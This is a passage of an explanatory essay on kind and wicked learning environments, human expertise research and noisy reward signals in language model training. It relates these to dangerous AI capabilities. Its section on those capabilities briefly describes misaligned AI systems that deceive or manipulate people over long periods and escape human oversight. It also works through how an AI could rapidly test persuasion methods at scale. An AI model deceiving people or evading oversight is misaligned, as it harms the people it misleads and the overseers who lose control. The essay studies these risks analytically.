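# Wicked learning environments and dangerous AI capabilities

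## Kind and wicked learning environments

In a wicked learning environment, a learner gains little from experience or draws the wrong lessons from it. Feedback is noisy, late, missing or misleading, or practice differs from the situations where the skill will be used. In a kind environment, feedback is plentiful, prompt and accurate, and practice resembles later use. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the two terms in a 2001 book, *Educating Intuition*, to help determine when to trust an experienced person's hunches. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems also acquire skills from feedback, and people seem to learn some of the skills that would make AI dangerous badly from experience.

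Hogarth's example was a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century, who had a reputation for recognising typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He believed that the tongue gave the disease away, so he felt patients' tongues before making his forecasts, and his forecasts of typhoid always came true. He did not wash his hands. "He was a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary," wrote the medical author Lewis Thomas, whom Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, quote. (Typhoid Mary was a cook of the same period who spread the disease without falling ill.)

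This man's feedback seemed excellent because he saw plenty of cases, the outcomes were clear, and his record had no errors. But his own hands affected the outcomes, so they were not a test of his judgement, and another hundred patients would only have made him more confident. Making the forecast without touching the patients would have exposed the mistake fairly quickly. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) gives a milder example, in which you smile at an acquaintance, who smiles back, and you conclude that the person likes you, even though they might not have smiled if you hadn't. Hogarth adds that people in wicked environments can become confident in responses that are quite inaccurate.

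### Where a skill is learned and where it is used

In a 2015 paper, Hogarth and colleagues turn this idea into a comparison between two settings. In the learning setting, a person learns a relationship, such as the one between a test score and later performance. In the target setting, the person uses it to predict or choose. The usual assumption in textbook statistics is that both settings are random samples from a single population. Hogarth and colleagues drop that assumption and ask how closely the information in the two settings matches.

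They give the example of a personnel manager who uses a test to choose job candidates. The settings match if the manager has seen how past applicants with a wide range of scores performed at work, and the new applicants resemble the old ones. They match even if scores and performance are only loosely related. The manager's predictions will then often be wrong, but what the manager learned about the test from past applicants still holds for new ones.

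Now suppose the company has only ever hired people who scored above 10. The manager does not know how the low scorers would have performed. Competent high scorers make the cut-off appear to work, even if the people turned down would have been just as good. The settings no longer match, and hiring more people by the same rule will not show how low scorers perform.

The mismatch can take other forms. The company may give its recruits excellent mentors, so that they do well partly because the company picked them. A manager who takes their success as proof of good selection makes the same error as the typhoid physician. The local university may lower its admission standards without the manager noticing, so that the strongest candidates stop applying. At the extreme, the manager judges candidates by something unrelated to the work, such as physical appearance. But change alone does not make an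 environment wicked. People learn the seasons well because past years show how the weather will change.

Hogarth and colleagues define "wicked" more narrowly than this section does. They apply it only to environments with systematic mismatches and class an environment with purely random error as kind, though they concede that people may predict worse in a kind environment with heavy noise than in some wicked ones. This section's definition also counts noise as a fault. For someone learning from thirty cases, heavy noise can do as much damage as a gap in the data, although a larger sample helps with the noise and may not help with the gap.

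People fail to correct for the mismatch mostly because they assume that what they have seen is representative. This assumption is easy to make, and it often works well enough when a judgement only needs to get the direction right. Even people who know that some cases are missing find it hard to correct for them, because the right correction depends on what those cases would have shown.

### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

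Good feedback helps only if there is something to learn. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) combines these two requirements. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had been impressed by the experts he studied, such as fireground commanders. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

Both accept the account of skilled intuition as recognition given by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the psychology of decision making. A cue in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind, and that knowledge supplies the answer. Skilled intuition therefore requires an environment with valid cues, meaning signs that bear a stable relation to what happens next, and an adequate opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A burning building probably does give early signs that it is about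 to collapse, and a commander who has attended enough fires can come to recognise them without being able to say what they are. The commander's confidence is a poor guide to whether he or she has learned these signs, because people with no skill become confident just as readily.

An environment can have high validity and still be uncertain. Poker is an example. Cards are hidden and luck decides many hands, but a player's cards and the bets around the table have a stable relation to the chances of winning. A bet that wins six times in ten is a good bet even though it loses the other four. Players who learn to find such bets do better over time, which for Kahneman and Klein is the mark of a high-validity game.

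Stock picking fails this test because other investors act on the same information. If investors could reliably tell from public information that a share was about to rise, they would buy it and push the price up until the opportunity had gone. The remaining price movements are close to unpredictable from public information, so a trader can practise for thirty years with prompt, exact feedback and have almost nothing to learn from it. A financial analyst may well be able to judge whether a company will succeed commercially, but cannot infer from that whether its shares are too cheap.

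### Hard tasks, ill-structured tasks and wicked problems

Three other ideas are easy to confuse with a wicked environment.

The difficulty of a task doesn't determine whether its learning environment is kind or wicked. Chess is very hard. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a master needs some 10,000 hours of practice and learns to recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. Yet chess is a kind environment, because the rules are fixed, the result of every game is clear, and practice games are like tournament games. The typhoid physician's environment was wicked, even though his task, as he practised it, took no skill.

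An ill-structured domain is not necessarily a wicked one. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, an essay from a publication on business expertise, explains that in an ill-structured domain the same concept looks very different from case to case. Two heart attacks may look quite different, and two companies may have different sources of competitive advantage, whereas the method for solving a quadratic equation never changes. This variation between cases doesn't determine what feedback the learner gets. The essay quotes Hogarth's book on emergency room physicians, who treat a patient and then send the patient home or to another ward, so they rarely see how the treatment turned out. Medicine has plenty of valid cues, but these doctors have a poor opportunity to learn them. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's contrasting example of a kind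 environment, in which meteorologists soon get accurate feedback on each forecast.

Commoncog concludes that people can build kinder learning environments in any domain, for example by writing down their reasons for each decision and reviewing them once they know the result. This seems right for the emergency physician, and a hospital could do much of this by sending outcomes back to the doctors concerned. The conclusion is less convincing for stock picking, which the essay also includes, because a journal can improve the feedback but cannot add cues that the market lacks.

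The "wicked problems" of planning theory share only the adjective with wicked learning environments. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that problems of social policy have no definitive, objective answers, because a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good to measure them against. In Hogarth's examples, a right answer exists but is hard to find out. The patient either had typhoid before the physician arrived or did not. Some tasks, such as setting a national economic strategy, are wicked in both senses, because the learner has bad evidence about a goal that people also dispute.

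### How a language model learns

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training rather than by hand. Most of the AI systems discussed today in connection with persuasion or planning are built on language models.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model receives passages from books, websites and computer code. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty,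 and repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict text well, a model has to learn a good deal about what the text describes, so it picks up grammar, facts and patterns of argument from the same task.

Pretraining is about as kind as an environment can be for learning to predict text. The model gets exact feedback on every token, across far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. For most other purposes, however, the learning setting differs from the target setting. A negotiation transcript shows what each side said but seldom what each would have accepted. Published research omits most of the projects that scientists abandoned, much as the personnel manager's files omit everyone who scored below 10.

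Developers then train the model further, largely by reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces answers or carries out tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can be based on human ratings, in which people compare pairs of answers. Developers commonly train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, since no staff could read the millions of answers that need a score. The reward can also be based on results that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or software passes its tests.

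Automatic checks and human ratings, the two sources of reward, have different weaknesses. Automatic checks are fast and usually accurate, but they exist for only some tasks. A five-year plan, for example, cannot be checked until the five years have passed, and even then no one can separate the plan's effects from everything else that happened. People can rate almost anything they can read, but a rating records how good an answer seemed to the rater, and a wrong answer can seem good.

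### Dangerous capabilities and superhuman skill

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) published an influential list of nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence and weapons acquisition. These are skills that could contribute to extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order. Most are on the list because they help whoever has them exert influence or threaten security. Some would also help a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, escape human oversight. Shevlane and colleagues want developers to test both whether a system is able to do harm and whether it tends to.

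The list includes persuasion and deception. Persuasion covers shaping people's beliefs, including towards falsehoods, and getting them to do things they would not otherwise do. Deception requires the system to make false statements, predict how a lie will affect the person who hears it, and keep track of what it must withhold to maintain the lie.

Strategic planning corresponds to two entries, political strategy and long-horizon planning. The entry on long-horizon planning describes a model that adapts its plans to obstacles and adversaries, and can plan in new settings without relying heavily on trial and error. In light of Hogarth's work, this is a demanding standard, because the planner must already have the skill when it enters a situation where feedback will come too late to help.

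Research taste is the ability to judge in advance which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. It is not listed under that name. The nearest entry is AI development, which covers building new AI systems and making the people who build them much more productive. The danger here is mostly indirect, because a system that chose experiments better than leading scientists do could speed up AI research and so lead sooner to systems with the other capabilities.

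Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several capabilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a later survey, argues that a deceptive system with strong planning could manipulate people over long periods. Another later survey, *AI Deception* (2025), describes long-term planning as a foundation for sustained deception when a system's objectives are misaligned. Regulators have taken up part of this concern. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers assess four risks in every case, including harmful manipulation and loss of control.

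How worrying this is depends on how capable the systems can become, and "superhuman", the usual word for the upper range, means little on its own. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term and gives the example of GPT-4, a language model that did well on the bar exam for American lawyers. A good mark suggests that a human candidate has other abilities a lawyer needs, because these tend to go together in people, but they may not in a language model. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined such claims for the language tests of its time and found that many comparisons favoured the machines or were otherwise unfair. It concluded that the evidence established neither superhuman performance nor human superiority.

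In its strict sense, "superhuman" means better than the best human experts at a stated task under stated conditions. A usable claim therefore names the people the system beat, the task and the conditions. In persuasion, for instance, beating a volunteer who typed for five minutes is very different from beating a professional negotiator who had time to prepare. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers who use a human baseline to publish the human results and any differences between the test the people took and the one the AI took.

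In a wicked environment, a machine could beat the best experts and still perform poorly, because the experts themselves may not be very good. Kahneman and Klein point to the political experts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

Weak human performance of this kind has two possible explanations. The world may contain too few valid cues, as Kahneman and Klein believe of long-term political forecasting, in which case more training would do little for a machine either. Or the cues may be there, and people may miss them because a career offers only a few dozen big decisions, with results that arrive late and have many possible causes. In that case, a system that practises far more, or that receives feedback no person ever gets, might far surpass the best human experts. Whether AI systems could do so in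 persuasion, deception, strategic planning and research taste depends on which explanation fits these skills and whether the feedback the systems actually receive is good enough.

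## Which human professions learn from experience

Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters become very good at their work, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and personnel selectors often perform poorly even after years in the job. The psychologist James Shanteau compared such professions to resolve a disagreement about experts. Researchers who studied decision making kept finding that experts had flawed judgement, whereas cognitive scientists kept finding that they outclassed novices in nearly every way. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) argued that both groups were right about the people they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly tested people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly tested people who work on static problems, such as physicists.

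Shanteau's good performers, as Kahneman and Klein list them, also include astronomers, soil judges, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. The poor performers include psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Shanteau accepted that knowledge, personality, thinking skills and decision strategies all contribute to competence, but thought that researchers had neglected the task itself. These are the task features that separated the two lists:

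| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| the material stays the same | the material keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree about what they are looking at | they disagree about it |
| problems are fairly predictable | problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| tasks repeat | each task is unique |
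| they get feedback | they get none |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem splits into parts | it does not |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Persuasion, deception and strategic planning mostly belong on the right side of the table, because they depend on how other people behave. But the table can't show which features make learning hard, since they tend to occur together. Some features on the left may even result from expertise, because people can build decision aids only once they understand a field. There are also exceptions, such as firefighters, who seem to learn a great deal from experience even though fires change by the minute.

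### Expertise in some tasks and not others

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise", meaning that a professional is skilled at some parts of the job and not others, and they believe that most professions are like this. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. This may be because auditors eventually find out whether customers paid, but may never find out about a fraud they missed.

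Physicians show the same unevenness. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) collects studies that correlate experts' judgements with outcomes. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. In one study, nine physicians estimated the probability of serious coronary artery disease, and their estimates correlated .47 with the results of a later imaging test. In another, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from 193 biopsy slides. Their ratings had a correlation of almost exactly zero with how long the patients lived, though the pathologists may still have described the slides accurately.

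Flying experience does not guarantee skill at judging the weather, either. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in a set of weather scenarios. They scored participants on whether the ratings told different scenarios apart and were alike for similar ones. The three groups did not differ significantly, and flight experience was unrelated to the scores.

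Professional weather forecasters predict temperature and precipitation very accurately. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found much larger differences between these two tasks than between individual forecasters, and the predictability of a task was an excellent guide to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein add that forecasters do less well with hail. Because performance varies by task within one profession, you can tell little from a job title about whether someone has learned from experience.

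### Firefighters and neonatal nurses

Fireground commanders, who lead firefighting companies, have to act before they can compare options systematically. In 1986 Klein and two colleagues investigated how they still make good decisions. The commanders usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two. The commanders imagined carrying out this option, changed it if they saw a flaw, and turned to another only if they could not fix the first. This works only if the first idea is usually good, and the commanders could draw on more than a decade of fires they had fought, discussed or imagined.

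In *Expertise*, Collins quotes an example from Klein's 1998 book *Sources of Power*. A lieutenant led his crew into a one-storey house to put out what seemed to be a simple kitchen fire. Water had less effect than he expected. He began to feel uneasy without knowing why, and ordered everyone out. As soon as they had left, the floor where they had been standing collapsed into a fire below.

Experts often cannot explain such judgements, so researchers in Klein's tradition interview them about particular incidents and infer which cues they used. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) did this with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how. Interviews about specific cases revealed a variety of warning signs, including some that no nursing or medical publication had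 described. Some signs were the opposite of those seen in infected adults, so the nurses could not have carried them over from adult medicine. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training programme.

Interviews of this kind are good at uncovering cues but poor at measuring accuracy. People remember the baby they saved or the floor that collapsed more readily than a false alarm, so their stories don't give an error rate. The nurses' evidence is stronger than the lieutenant's story because a blood test provides an independent check on each suspicion and the cues held up at a second hospital.

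### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Meehl attributed this partly to clinicians' systematic errors, such as forgetting how common an outcome is in general when discussing a particular patient.

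Later reviews mostly support Meehl. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) describes a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 medical and psychological studies. Formulas typically matched or beat people, although people did better in a few cases.

Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) helped to show where the clinicians were going wrong. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists saw only a patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. He did this without using the patients' diagnoses, and ended up with 29 simple formulas, each imitating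 one clinician.

For 86% of the clinicians, the formula that imitated their judgements was more accurate than they were. Even when Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of the comparisons. A clinician who is tired, bored or distracted may judge the same scores differently, whereas a formula always gives the same answer. Researchers call this method "bootstrapping", because it improves a person's judgements without any information about the right answers.

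Accuracy here means the correlation with the real diagnoses:

| Source of the judgement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | .28 |
| Formula imitating the typical clinician | .31 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | .35 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Simple formula using five of the scores | .44 |
| Best possible weighting of all 11 scores | .46 |

Consistency accounts for surprisingly little of the gap between .28 and .46. An equation that Goldberg used shows why:

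accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best weighting of the scores predicts the diagnoses (.46), and Rₛ is how closely the clinician's ratings follow a fixed weighting (.77). G is how well the clinician's weighting agrees with the best one (.68). C, which was small (.08), measures any valid insight that a simple weighting misses, such as an informative combination of scores.

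For the typical clinician, the first part of the equation is about .24 and the second about .05, which give the observed .28 after rounding. A simple formula that imitates the clinician is perfectly consistent, so Rₛ rises to 1 and the first part rises to .31. The second part disappears because the formula cannot reproduce the clinician's insight into combinations of scores. The net gain is only .03. Most of the remaining gap, from .31 to .46, came from giving the scores the wrong weights.

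Averaging the judgments of all 29 clinicians removes much of the random error, as well as mistakes that only individuals made. The average was still much less accurate than the five-score formula, so the clinicians must have shared some mistakes. One would expect this of people who learned from the same textbooks and rarely found out whether they were right.

The advantage of imitation extends beyond this group. Kaufmann and Wittmann combined 35 studies and found that formulas imitating people were generally more accurate than the people. They found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts or novices. In one of the exceptions, clinicians and students both estimated IQ from an inkblot test more accurately than the formulas imitating them. Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges received feedback, reasoning that people seldom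 get it in real life, so their result does not show how well people could learn with feedback.

### Two standards of expertise

Researchers in Klein's and Kahneman's traditions reach different conclusions partly because they measure expertise differently. Those in Klein's tradition usually rely on the judgement of peers. For example, they count a fire captain as an expert if other firefighters say that a fire would not have spread so far had that captain been there. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition prefer to compare people with a model that makes the best possible use of the same information.

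Whether experts appear skilled can depend on whether they are compared with their colleagues or with a formula. The best of the 29 clinicians were skilled compared with their colleagues, but all 29 did worse than the five-score formula, which only adds three questionnaire scores and subtracts two others. Even the formula misjudged many patients. The firefighting studies did not compare commanders with a formula, so a formula might have outperformed them too. Weather forecasters do well by either standard, since they were more accurate than an operational forecasting model and about as accurate as a statistical formula.

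Peer judgement is the weaker standard where feedback is poor, because colleagues who have all learned the same wrong lesson will admire one another. The typhoid physician, for example, had an excellent reputation. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* therefore defines expertise partly by superior performance that a person can reproduce. But researchers can apply the model standard only where they have recorded the cues and the outcomes, and much of what a fire commander notices in a burning building is never recorded as a number.

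### Psychotherapists and the value of practice

Psychotherapists offer a more direct test of learning, because researchers can follow the same therapists as they gain experience. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere et al., 2016) examined 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at an American university's counselling centre. Patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life before every session, and therapists could see the scores during treatment. The data covered an average of 4.7 years of each therapist's work.

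Simon Goldberg and colleagues found that therapists' patients improved about as much as those in clinical trials. On average, though, therapists' results declined very slightly as they gained experience, even after the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were. Some therapists did improve. Experienced therapists also had fewer patients quit after only one or two sessions, perhaps because a patient quitting is much clearer feedback than a change in a questionnaire score. Germer and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 and largely found no relation between experience and results.

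These findings are less damning than they sound. Half the therapists had 19 or fewer patients in the data, which is not much experience for learning anything subtle. Many had also worked elsewhere before, so they may already have done most of their learning. And a patient's score shows whether the patient improved, but not whether a different approach would have worked better. In another 2016 study, at a clinic with a clearer feedback system, Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues found signs that therapists can improve with experience.

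Some therapists seem to be better than others. Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2026) note in *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* that differences between therapists often account for up to 15% of the variation in patients' results in face-to-face therapy. They studied a standardised online treatment for depression, in which therapists mainly wrote feedback to clients. The therapist accounted for less than 1% of the variation in symptom change, and therapists who had treated more clients did no better. When a standardised programme provides most of the treatment, therapists have little to learn about improving results.

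Time in a job is also a crude measure of practice. The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that skill depends on deliberate practice, meaning training designed to correct particular weaknesses. A 2014 meta-analysis by Macnamara and colleagues found that such practice accounted for a substantial share of the differences in people's performance in games, but almost none in professions. Ericsson replied that many of the studies had counted activities that did not meet his definition.

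The contrast fits the idea that games are kinder environments, but it is weak evidence that professionals do not learn. If all surgeons practise for about the same number of hours, those hours cannot explain why some surgeons are better than others, even if every surgeon has learned a great deal. Games also measure skill more precisely than most professions do, so any effect of practice is easier to detect in games.

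People also differ in how quickly they learn. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, a 2020 review, describes a study in which beginners learned a simple piano piece, and general intelligence explained about 30% of the variation in how fast they learned it. Ericsson expected the advantage of higher intelligence to shrink as people acquired skills specific to the field.

Evidence on deliberate practice among therapists is thin. *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists* (Chow, Miller and colleagues, 2015) reported that therapists who spent more time trying to improve their skills got better results, but the finding was based on only 17 therapists. Janse and colleagues repeated the study in 2022 and found that the time therapists said they spent on learning did not predict how their clients fared.

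### From human failure to machine failure

A field may be predictable even if intelligent people spend decades in it without learning to predict its outcomes, so their failure doesn't mean a machine will fail too. The clinicians performed poorly, but a simple formula did considerably better with the same 11 scores. The scores contained useful information, which the clinicians weighted wrongly and used inconsistently.

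People can also fail to learn from experience when they could have calculated the answer without any practice. Collins describes an experiment by Ball and colleagues (1991), in which 72 business students made 20 offers for a company and saw the result each time. In the standard version of this problem, the company is worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner, and 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that covers it. If the buyer offers $60, the owner accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less, so its average value in those cases is $30. That makes it worth $45 on average to the buyer, who loses $15. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the best offer is $0, but only five students worked this out. Luck probably misled some of the others, since about a third of accepted offers make a profit.

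A machine could also learn from far more cases than one career provides, but only if someone has recorded what happened. If the records contain only experts' opinions, a machine can learn to imitate the experts. In Goldberg's study, imitating one typical clinician raised accuracy from .28 to .31, and averaging 29 clinicians raised it to .35. The best of the 29 imitations reached .43, more than any clinician managed, but Goldberg saw no sure way to identify the best judge without knowing the patients' actual diagnoses. AI systems that learn from human ratings could face the same difficulty.

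Even the best weighting of the 11 scores left almost four-fifths of the variation in diagnoses unexplained. A more complicated formula might have done somewhat better, but a large improvement would probably have required other information about the patients. Finding such information is a skill in itself, and Goldberg thought that people should concentrate on it and leave the weighing of cues to formulas. The neonatal nurses had found signs of infection that no textbook listed, and a formula built from the textbooks would have missed them.

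## Noisy, delayed, missing and misleading feedback

Noisy, delayed, missing and misleading feedback all make a learning environment wicked, but they need different remedies. A learner can overcome noise by collecting more cases, which a computer system can often do much faster than a person. Misleading feedback is harder to overcome, because more of it strengthens the wrong lesson.

| Fault | Example | What more of the same feedback does |
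|---|---|---|
| Noisy | A good sales pitch fails because the customer is in a bad mood | Lets random errors cancel out |
| Delayed | A company finds out after two years whether a merger paid off | Helps, but only once the results arrive |
| Missing | An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have worked | Leaves the gap as it was |
| Misleading | People rate a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one | Strengthens the wrong lesson |

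Feedback can have several of these faults at once. If profits fall two years after a merger, the feedback is late, the fall may be due to bad luck, and nobody can see what would have happened without the merger.

### Noise and the size of the sample

Noise hides small differences. Suppose that a canvasser, who goes from door to door asking people to support a cause, succeeds in half of her conversations, and that a new method would raise this to 51%. To find out whether the new method is better, she needs roughly this many conversations with each method:

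n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% if the methods are equally good (the significance level), and 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). With rates of 0.51 and 0.50, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4999 ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,200 conversations per method. Testing both methods would take her almost 16 years if she holds 5,000 conversations a year, and would take about two hours for an AI system that holds a million a day.

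| Improvement on a 50% success rate | Conversations per method | Canvasser (5,000 a year) | AI system (1 million a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 | 8 weeks | 1 minute |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 7 months | 5 minutes |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 16 years | 2 hours |
| 0.1 points | 3.9 million | 1,570 years | 8 days |

Because the formula squares the difference, an improvement a tenth of the size takes a hundred times as many conversations to detect. A canvasser can learn from experience that one method is much better than another, but won't notice a one-point gain. Yet twenty independent one-point improvements could together raise a success rate from 50% to about 70%, and the system could test all twenty in two days.

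This advantage depends on someone recording the outcomes. A chat log shows what people typed, but seldom whether they still held their new opinion a month later. The system should also choose between the methods at random, so that a news story in the middle of the test affects both equally. Large organisations can do the same thing without AI. A campaign with 1,000 canvassers, for example, could finish the one-point test in under a week by pooling their records. Nobody can use the method where cases are scarce, as with wars, because there have been far fewer than 78,400 comparable ones.

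Errors in the records make the test longer. If a fraction *e* of the outcomes are wrong at random, the observed difference is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, and the number of conversations needed is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − 2*e*)². When 40% of the records are wrong, the learner needs 25 times as many conversations, so the system's test takes about two days instead of two hours. At 50%, the records contain no information.

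In early experiments, Li, Das and Taylor (2024, *CANDERE-COACH*) trained programs on simple games, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, using a simulated teacher who approved or disapproved of individual moves. With unlimited feedback, even a standard method learned to balance the pole when 40% of the teacher's verdicts were wrong. With limited feedback, the standard method could fail, so they added a filter that found suspicious verdicts and reversed some of them. The filter needed a small set of verdicts known to be right.

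### Noisy rewards in language models

When a language model learns mathematics or programming with an automatic checker, it attempts each problem several times, and the training program makes the attempts with above-average marks more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the checker makes random mistakes. In their mathematical model, the direction of learning depends on one number:

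J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

J is the share of right answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. If J is above zero, the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect checker, but more slowly. If J is zero, the model's accuracy drifts, and if J is below zero, the model becomes less accurate. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python programs and found that training began to make it worse instead of better at about the predicted point.

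In practice, training stops before reaching that eventual result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers. It reports that in Rad's own experiments, a J of 0.3 led to scores of about 15 or 16, compared with 21 with accurate checking. For a given J, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found smaller losses. They trained a model on 374 programming problems and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts at the same problem. When they did this 20% of the time, the model's score was within one percentage point of its score with accurate results, and at 30% it was about two points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the range runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Beyond 40%, performance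 dropped substantially.

The kind of noise also mattered. Reversing a whole group of results trains the model in exactly the wrong direction for that group, but accurate groups outnumber reversed ones, so training still moves the model in the right direction on average. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of 10% of individual attempts, the best score fell from 0.90 to 0.86, although they ran this version only twice with their main model.

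A dispute over whether models can learn well from wrong answer keys turned out to be largely about what counts as noise. Several studies had reported that they can. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked a supposedly 100% wrong answer key and found that at least 16% of its answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. After they removed the right answers, a model trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than one trained on a correct key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

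Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people make. They found mistakes in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected them by hand. Training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sides by separating random reversals from consistently wrong answers. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's key came from a model's own mistakes, so training on them rewarded the model for errors it was already inclined to make. Misleading feedback of this kind does not tend to average out, so studies of random reversals are poor evidence about it.

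In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that a Qwen model gained 21 points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so the Qwen model cannot have learned any mathematics from them.

One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that its pretraining data included widely used test problems. When they generated new arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Another explanation is that clipping, a safeguard that limits the size of each update, may strengthen habits the model already has. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's output is.

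The learner's earlier training also affects the results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which two versions of a model, saved at different points in its early training, learned from exactly the same responses and random rewards. Their results differed, so the responses and rewards alone could not explain them. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unsettled.

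Most of this evidence comes from short problems with definite answers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for long tasks in which a system takes many actions. The results are therefore more informative about noise in mathematics than in strategic planning.

### Delay and credit assignment

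Late feedback makes it hard to tell which action caused a result, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. The simplest form of RL handles it by giving every action in an attempt credit for the final reward. If a negotiation ends well, the training program makes every move in it more likely, including the bad ones. Over many negotiations, these errors gradually cancel out because good moves appear in more of the successes and bad moves in more of the failures.

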